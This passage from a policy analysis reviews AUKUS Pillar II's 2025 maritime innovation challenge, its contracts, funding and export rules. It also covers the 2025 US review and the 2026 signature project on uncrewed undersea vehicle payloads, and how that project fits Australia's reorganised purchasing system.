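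Australia paid a little under half of the known total for the 2025 round and should be able to examine the results of all eight projects, which is probably the biggest financial advantage of working together. Even with access to a prototype, Australia would still be a long way from having the equipment on a ship.

None of the governments promises to buy anything. The contracts pay for research, a prototype and a demonstration, which are supposed to show the navies whether the technology works and what it would cost to adopt. A navy that wants the technology then needs separate approval and a new contract. It's reasonable not to commit to a product before anyone has built it, but a small company may have no income from its prototype while it waits for a decision. Australia's earlier innovation programmes had the same problem, and the challenge rules don't solve it.

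### Plan and outcome

| | Plan, April 2025 | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 decisions | 1 September 2025 (provisional) | No announcement in 2025 |
| Contracts | Start in November 2025 | UK winners announced on 30 May 2026, the US award on 9 June and Australian contracts on 10 July |
| Awards | 3 to 10 | 8 known |
| Total funding | Up to US$8 million | A little over US$9 million |
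| Demonstrations | November 2026 | Two British companies in October 2026; Australian companies due by the end of the year |

DASA's *AUKUS Maritime Challenge Webinar Slides* (2025) gave 18 August 2025 for the Stage 2 decisions. By mid-April, before the competition had closed, the date had moved to 1 September. Australia announced its contracts eight months after the planned start, and none of the three bodies has publicly explained this longer delay.

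If the Australian contracts began in July 2026, the companies would have less than six months until their demonstrations, instead of the planned 12 months. Either some of the work started before the announcements, or the companies will demonstrate unfinished prototypes. The Florida team described a 12-month programme in June 2026, so its work will probably run into 2027.

SEA and Decision Analysis Services demonstrated their software off San Diego in October 2026, during Maritime Big Play. Newsroom America quotes SEA's Marcus Donnelly as saying the event would let the company "further test, refine and evolve the technology", which suggests that development isn't over. There are no published measurements from either demonstration, and no public results yet from ASCA's three contracts.

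L3Harris has had a related success with Rock Lobster, an underwater relay that worked with American equipment off Hawaii in July 2026. The company's press release, published in Seapower Magazine as *L3Harris' "Rock Lobster" Acoustic Communications System Advances AUKUS Undersea Warfare Capabilities* (2026), includes the Maritime Innovation Challenge among the activities that helped refine the relay. But the trial took place in the same month that ASCA announced its contract with L3Harris, and the Australian Department of Defence (2026) credited earlier testing at Maritime Big Play. Neither the company nor the department says that ASCA's contract paid for Rock Lobster, so the trial should not be counted as a result of that contract.

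The total funding was also higher than planned. *Australian firms win $4.3m in AUKUS undersea technology contracts* (Singsit, 2026) converts Australia's A$6.2 million to US$4.3 million. The British £3 million is worth roughly US$4 million, and the Florida award adds US$1 million. The total, about US$9.3 million, exceeds DASA's ceiling of US$8 million by more than a tenth but is close to the US$9 million in ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Challenge Seeks Proposals for Undersea C2 Systems*. Exchange rate changes may explain part of the difference. If DIU made other awards without publicity, the total is higher.

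### One competition or three?

*AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast*, an article in The Strategist, argued that the partners still evaluate and fund companies through national processes, so projects often go through three processes instead of one. This misaligns timetables and makes it harder to agree on standards.

The complaint fits the 2024 round well. There were three sets of rules and three groups of winners, and although foreign experts were to help assess the British entries, the three competitions remained separate. Defence Online (2024) described that round as the template for later challenges, but in 2025 the partners changed the process so that all three countries evaluated every submission and made a joint decision at Stage 1. The complaint about evaluation is therefore mostly out of date.

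Each country decided whom to invite and signed its own contracts under its own terms, which the partners had harmonised only "as far as possible". The results came out on three dates over six weeks.

A single contracting office might have avoided some of this, but it would need a shared budget, and each country has its own legal requirements for spending public money. Each navy would also still decide for itself whether to buy the finished product. The Strategist's other proposals address that problem more directly. Under them, Australia would give Pillar II visible lines in the defence investment plan, and give each package of equipment a named leader, quarterly trials and a date for first use. Companies could then see whether a customer was likely after the prototype.

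The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (December 2026) credits Pillar II in its summary with important mechanisms for cooperation and experimentation, but adds that the real test is whether it delivers. The challenges fit that description, since the second was a better mechanism than the first but neither has yet led to a publicly announced purchase.

### Trade without licences

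Sharing a prototype can also mean exporting it. In the 2024 competition, DASA rejected any company that couldn't confirm it would be able to get the necessary export licences. Since 1 September 2024, companies, universities and research bodies in the three countries have been able to supply one another with most military goods, technologies and services without a permit, along with most "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Australian Department of Defence says this licence-free environment has cut businesses' costs and opened up hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of trade.

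"Most" excludes a list of technologies that still need permission. On 30 May 2026 the defence ministers promised to take "expeditious and practical steps" to shorten the list, in a joint statement reproduced in Caithness Business' *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* (2026). The ministers didn't name the technologies or set a date for removing any, and the department doesn't name them in its description of the rules, so it's hard to judge from these statements how much the exclusions affect Pillar II's own work.

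Seven months after the new rules began, the organisers of the 2025 challenge advised companies to check how long any necessary export licence would take. A company that waited too long for a licence could miss its demonstration. The arrangement also covers only the three AUKUS countries, so projects with partners elsewhere, such as Hydromea in Switzerland, may need licences that a team drawn only from those countries would not.

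A separate Advanced Capabilities Industry Forum, which the partners set up in 2024, brings officials and companies together to discuss barriers of this kind.

### The next challenge

The Australian Department of Defence says the partners are developing a third challenge. They haven't published its subject, budget or opening date. The first two challenges opened in March of successive years, but the third did not open the following March.

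There is little public evidence of ASCA, DIU and UKDI working directly with one another outside the challenges. Companies they fund meet at Maritime Big Play, and the three bodies may well exchange ideas and contacts in private. They have demonstrably built a way to judge submissions jointly, which they have used once.

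## From the US review to the first signature project, 2025 to 2026

### The criticism of mid-2025

By the middle of 2025 Pillar II had been running for almost four years and had put no publicly known equipment into service. Dean and Nason of the United States Studies Centre (USSC) called it "a solution in search of a problem", arguing that the three governments had chosen technologies first and then looked for military uses. Four broad areas became eight within months, and nobody had to say which operational problem each one would solve. Officials therefore had no good basis for ranking the areas, and each country followed its own priorities.

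Dean and Nason compared this with the submarine programme, which had a defined goal, a plan running to 2053 and an Australian agency of more than 550 people. Pillar II had much less support. The UK Ministry of Defence had replaced its entire Pillar II team, so the new officials had to learn about the programme and the industry from scratch. Dean and Nason thought that ASCA had "struggled to make progress" in its first two years, and they welcomed its move to the Vice Chief's group.

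They also complained about funding. The governments took three years to decide to pay for Pillar II out of existing national programmes, which left companies and universities unable to see where the money would go. Dean and Nason found no AUKUS-specific funding for near-term capabilities outside the innovation challenge. This is slightly overstated, since the hypersonic testing agreement and Australia's 2023 budget both set money aside for Pillar II, but companies still can't plan for funding unless they can identify it in the budget papers.

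Business groups had similar concerns. In *Developing industry capability and partnerships for AUKUS Pillar 2*, the Australian employers' association Ai Group called for formal ways to coordinate defence officials, companies and researchers across the three countries. It also wanted a public strategy with timelines, a defined path from laboratory to military unit and dedicated funding, according to The Strategist. *Australia's AUKUS Pillar II Opportunity* (2025), by the Business Council of Australia and the American Chamber of Commerce in Australia, argued that private capital could help if it had the right incentives, but that banks, manufacturers and universities first needed to understand what Pillar II offered them.

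The critics agreed that Pillar II should do fewer things but disagreed on how to choose them. Dean and Nason wanted one to three prominent programmes, each using technology already close to service to address a problem that all three militaries share. They also wanted a joint fund, with the contributing countries sharing the intellectual property. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, proposed three capabilities: autonomy, long-range strike, and integrated air and missile defence. The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* supported that list in August 2025. The CSIS list is shorter than the official one, but each item could still cover dozens of unrelated projects.

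At the time, the governments replied mainly by pointing to their reform of export rules. Dean and Nason accepted that the reform was essential, but said it delivered nothing to the armed forces. They also acknowledged that secret work might be further along than was publicly known. A year later, John Healey, the UK defence secretary, gave a more direct answer. "For too long with AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little," he said, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). He added that the three current governments had changed this.

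### The US review and the four areas

The Pentagon reviewed AUKUS from June to December 2025. CSIS's *The AUKUS Inflection* played down fears that the United States might withdraw, citing support from senior members of the Trump administration. At his confirmation hearing for secretary of state, for example, Marco Rubio had called AUKUS "almost a blueprint" for working with partners.

The review supported continuing AUKUS. Most of what became public about it concerned submarines. The Nightly's *Pentagon AUKUS report* quotes the US congressman Joe Courtney as saying the review had identified critical deadlines for all three countries. Pat Conroy, Australia's defence industry minister, took the review as confirmation that AUKUS was "full steam ahead". Two months later, USSC's *Is AUKUS Pillar II a solution in need of a problem?* (2026) noted there was still comparatively little information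 on how the review had dealt with Pillar II.

The review held up at least one decision, on a proposal to cut Pillar II to four areas. While the review was under way, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the UK prime minister's special representative on AUKUS, told a parliamentary committee that Australia had agreed to the four areas and that American officials were considering them, according to Shephard's *AUKUS Pillar 2 could narrow focus to “four key areas”*. He hoped to go ahead with the proposal once the review was over, but he couldn't say which areas it covered.

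The three defence ministers met at the Pentagon on 10 December 2025. In the Australian Defence Ministers' *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025), they gave Pillar II one sentence, promising faster delivery "with particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives" but naming no capability areas.

None of the three governments has published the list of four since. In June 2026, the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* still listed all six technology areas. Undersea warfare is almost certainly one of the four, because it is the subject of the first signature project. The other three are unconfirmed, and so is American agreement to the proposal as a whole.

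The ministers' emphasis on the near term may matter more than the list, because an area could stay on the list and still lose money and attention if it has nothing ready for use. Quantum technologies look most at risk, since their main published result is a comparison of laboratory clocks. Shephard's *Five years on* named common payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare as the likely next priorities, but that is a trade publication's forecast.

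### The signature project

On 30 May 2026, in Singapore, the ministers announced the first Pillar II project with a public name and a delivery date. The three countries will develop payloads and enabling systems for their UUVs, with delivery starting in 2027.

A payload is whatever a vehicle carries to do its task. According to Defence Technology Review's *AUKUS Pillar II tees off on USVs* (2026), the weapons are likely to include torpedoes, sea mines and possibly missiles launched from under water. Other payloads might be sonars, cameras and equipment for intercepting signals, and a large UUV might carry smaller UUVs.

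Enabling systems connect the vehicles to one another and to crewed ships, submarines and aircraft. Communication is the hardest part. Baird Maritime's *AUKUS pillar two lunges for an operational capability underwater* explains that crewed submarines often rely on very low frequency radio, which carries too little data to manage a group of UUVs guarding a cable. A laser can reach a submerged vehicle only down to about 70 metres. One option is to send messages by satellite to an aircraft or surface vessel, which would pass them to the UUV. ASCA's contracts from the 2025 challenge address part of this problem.

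The project lets each country choose its own vehicles, which is probably why the partners could agree on it. Australia was already buying Ghost Shark and the Royal Navy had Excalibur, so a common vehicle would have required one of them to change its plans.

#### Two phases

The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) sets out two phases. In the first, each country develops its own payloads, concentrating on a different type of effect, and the other two fit those payloads to their vehicles. In the second, the partners jointly develop and produce enabling technologies and payloads, including the next generation.

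To carry another country's payload, a vehicle must have a hold of the right size, supply the right power, exchange data with the payload and stay balanced in the water. A weapon must also be safe to carry and release. The partners plan to make fitting payloads easier with shared standards. They also want common control systems, so that their forces can direct one another's vehicles, and agreed ways of using the vehicles in operations.

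Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reports an early example of this kind of integration, in which Excalibur launched an American torpedo.

The British share of the first phase appears to be sensors. The UK Ministry of Defence said its payloads would help the Royal Navy detect threats to undersea infrastructure, and Naval Today reported on three new sensor payloads in November 2026. Australia's share is less clear. Australia revealed several payloads in October, but Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026) says that work "complements" the signature project. The ministers didn't say whether any of these payloads would be among the first deliveries. The American share is not public.

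The 2027 date applies only to the start of delivery. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, promised to put a capability "into the hands of the war fighter next year", and the British expect the first capabilities to be in service by then. None of the governments has said how many payloads will arrive or which will come first. The second phase has no public date, and Defence Technology Review expects the whole effort to run well into the 2030s.

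#### Who leads it, and who pays

David Nockels, who heads the Defence division for trade, regulation and AUKUS advanced capabilities, is the public face of the project in Australia. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) quoted him when it presented the project in June, but didn't name a project manager or mention ASCA. In October, ministers named ASCA among the developers of Australia's payloads. ASCA therefore contributes to the project, but nothing published suggests that it is in charge.

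Only the UK has published a budget. Healey committed more than £150 million, roughly A$290 million at mid-2026 exchange rates. That is 50 times what the UK spent on the 2025 innovation challenge and almost twice what Australia set aside in 2023 for all of Pillar II over four years.

Marles also spoke of "real money" but gave no figure. Australia plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over the decade on uncrewed undersea warfare. Some of the A$4.1 billion left after the Ghost Shark purchase may well go to the signature project, but the government hasn't said how much. The United States has published no figure for the project either.

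### How far this meets the criticism

| What critics wanted | What the governments have provided | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A military problem as the starting point | A list of undersea missions | A ranking of those missions |
| Fewer priorities | One named project | A public decision on the other areas |
| Visible funding | More than £150 million from the UK | Australian and American figures |
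| Quick results | Delivery starting in 2027 | Quantities and named products |
| Clear leadership | An Australian official who speaks for the project | A named project manager |

The project is an improvement on a list of technologies. It has a date the public can check, and it builds on existing vehicles, much as Dean and Nason had recommended.

The project is less focused than it first appears. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* (2026), which summarises the ministers' statement, lists ten tasks: seabed protection, surveillance, reconnaissance, strike, logistics, anti-submarine warfare, anti-surface warfare, mine countermeasures, electronic warfare and manoeuvre in contested coastal waters. That is most of what a navy might want a UUV to do. Unless the partners have privately agreed which tasks come first, they could again struggle to choose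 between priorities, this time within the project.

Companies still lack much of the information they asked for. An Australian sonar maker now knows that the three navies want UUV payloads, but not how much Australia will spend or whether Australia intends to leave sensors to the British.

Export rules could also slow the work. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* found that classified UUV payloads, which the project may need to share, are excluded from licence-free trade. When the firm wrote, the ministers had not yet acted on their promise to shorten the list of excluded technologies.

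Another concern is that the project, if it succeeds, could make conflict more likely. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* supports the project's aim of improving undersea awareness and strike options, but warns of "new and underexplored escalation risks". It describes the payloads as AI-enabled, a term the official fact sheet doesn't use. Even without AI, interchangeable payloads could create such a risk, because a foreign navy that detects a UUV may be unable to tell whether it is carrying a camera or a mine, and might assume it is a mine. The governments' public descriptions of the project don't address this risk.

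### Australia's new purchasing system

A payload that works still has to go through Australia's purchasing system, which the government reorganised in July 2026. The Vice Chief of the Defence Force is responsible for working out what the ADF needs and preparing projects for approval. A new Defence Delivery Group acquires the projects once they are approved, and will become the Defence Delivery Agency in July 2027.

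Suppose that an ASCA-funded underwater modem does well in its demonstration. Under this division of work, its route into service would probably be:

1. ASCA and the Navy give the results to the force designers.
2. The force designers decide whether the Navy needs the modem. If so, they add it to an existing project or propose a new one.
3. The project gets approval and money.
4. The Defence Delivery Group negotiates a contract and buys the modem in quantity.
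5. The Navy installs it, trains its crews and starts using it.

The first two steps should be easier than they were in 2023, because ASCA and the force designers now have the same boss. The difficult handover is between the third and fourth steps. A delivery organisation that receives only approved projects has little reason to get involved while a prototype is still being developed, so it may discover late that the company can't manufacture the product at scale or support it for 20 years. This is largely why critics of ASCA's original design wanted project directors to commit early. The reform makes it clearer who is responsible for buying, but doesn't by itself get project directors to commit early.

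The quickest route for a small product is probably to join an approved project. A modem that fits Ghost Shark could become an upgrade to a fleet the Navy is already receiving, while one with no vehicle to carry it would need its own case for funding.

The Delivery Group becomes an agency in the same year that the first signature payloads are due, so the people responsible for buying the payloads may be changing organisations at the same time. This may not matter much if the first payloads are additions to existing contracts.

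### Assessments at five years

Around the fifth anniversary of AUKUS, commentators credited the partners with what they had set up but reserved judgement on the results. Edel (2026) wrote in *AUKUS Turns Five* in September that the partnership had "built the scaffolding for deterrence" and now had to prove that it could bear weight.

In October, John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen argued in ASPI's *Undersea power* (2026) that Australians should judge AUKUS by the undersea capability it builds before the submarines arrive, including people, industry and infrastructure. Their test is whether Australia can shape its own surroundings better with AUKUS than it could have without it. They wanted the government to publish a capability report so that Parliament could judge this for itself. The comparison is fair but hard to make, because Australia might have bought Ghost Shark and developed payloads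 for it anyway.

Bryce Barros made the most practical proposal for Pillar II itself, in a policy brief that ASPI published on 3 December 2026. Under his proposal, the partners would start with a shared operational problem and agree what their forces must be able to do. They would then check whether existing or planned equipment, different tactics or better interoperability would be enough. Only the remaining gaps would go to experiments and innovation programmes.

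To protect a seabed cable, for example, the partners might agree that they need to find and identify an intruder within a certain number of hours. They would first test whether their patrol aircraft and current UUVs could do this by sharing data. If the vehicles found the intruder but couldn't report it in time, ASCA and its counterparts could run a challenge to improve communication. The 2025 challenge dealt with much the same technology, but its organisers asked for better communication in general and didn't tie the challenge to any public operational requirement of this kind.

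Barros would do this through existing AUKUS and national institutions, which makes his plan easier to adopt than the joint fund Dean and Nason wanted. But each country would still control its own budget, so the partners could agree on a need and still fail to fund a way to meet it.

He proposes two measures of success: performance against the agreed requirements, and the time from agreeing on a need to first putting equipment into service. Counting initiatives or demonstrations would not be enough. This would be a sharp change for a programme whose published achievements are nearly all trials. Both measures are needed, because governments could shorten the time by choosing easy problems, or meet a demanding requirement ten years late. Undersea requirements are likely to be secret, so outsiders might see only the dates unless governments published something like the report that Blaxland and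 Rosengreen want.

The time to first delivery depends on the starting point used. If the partners agreed on the need for UUV payloads when they announced the signature project in May 2026, a first delivery in 2027 would take between 7 and 19 months, which is very fast for defence equipment. But the Pentagon was already seeking money for such payloads in its 2024 budget, which it drew up in 2023. The same delivery would take about four years if counted from then.
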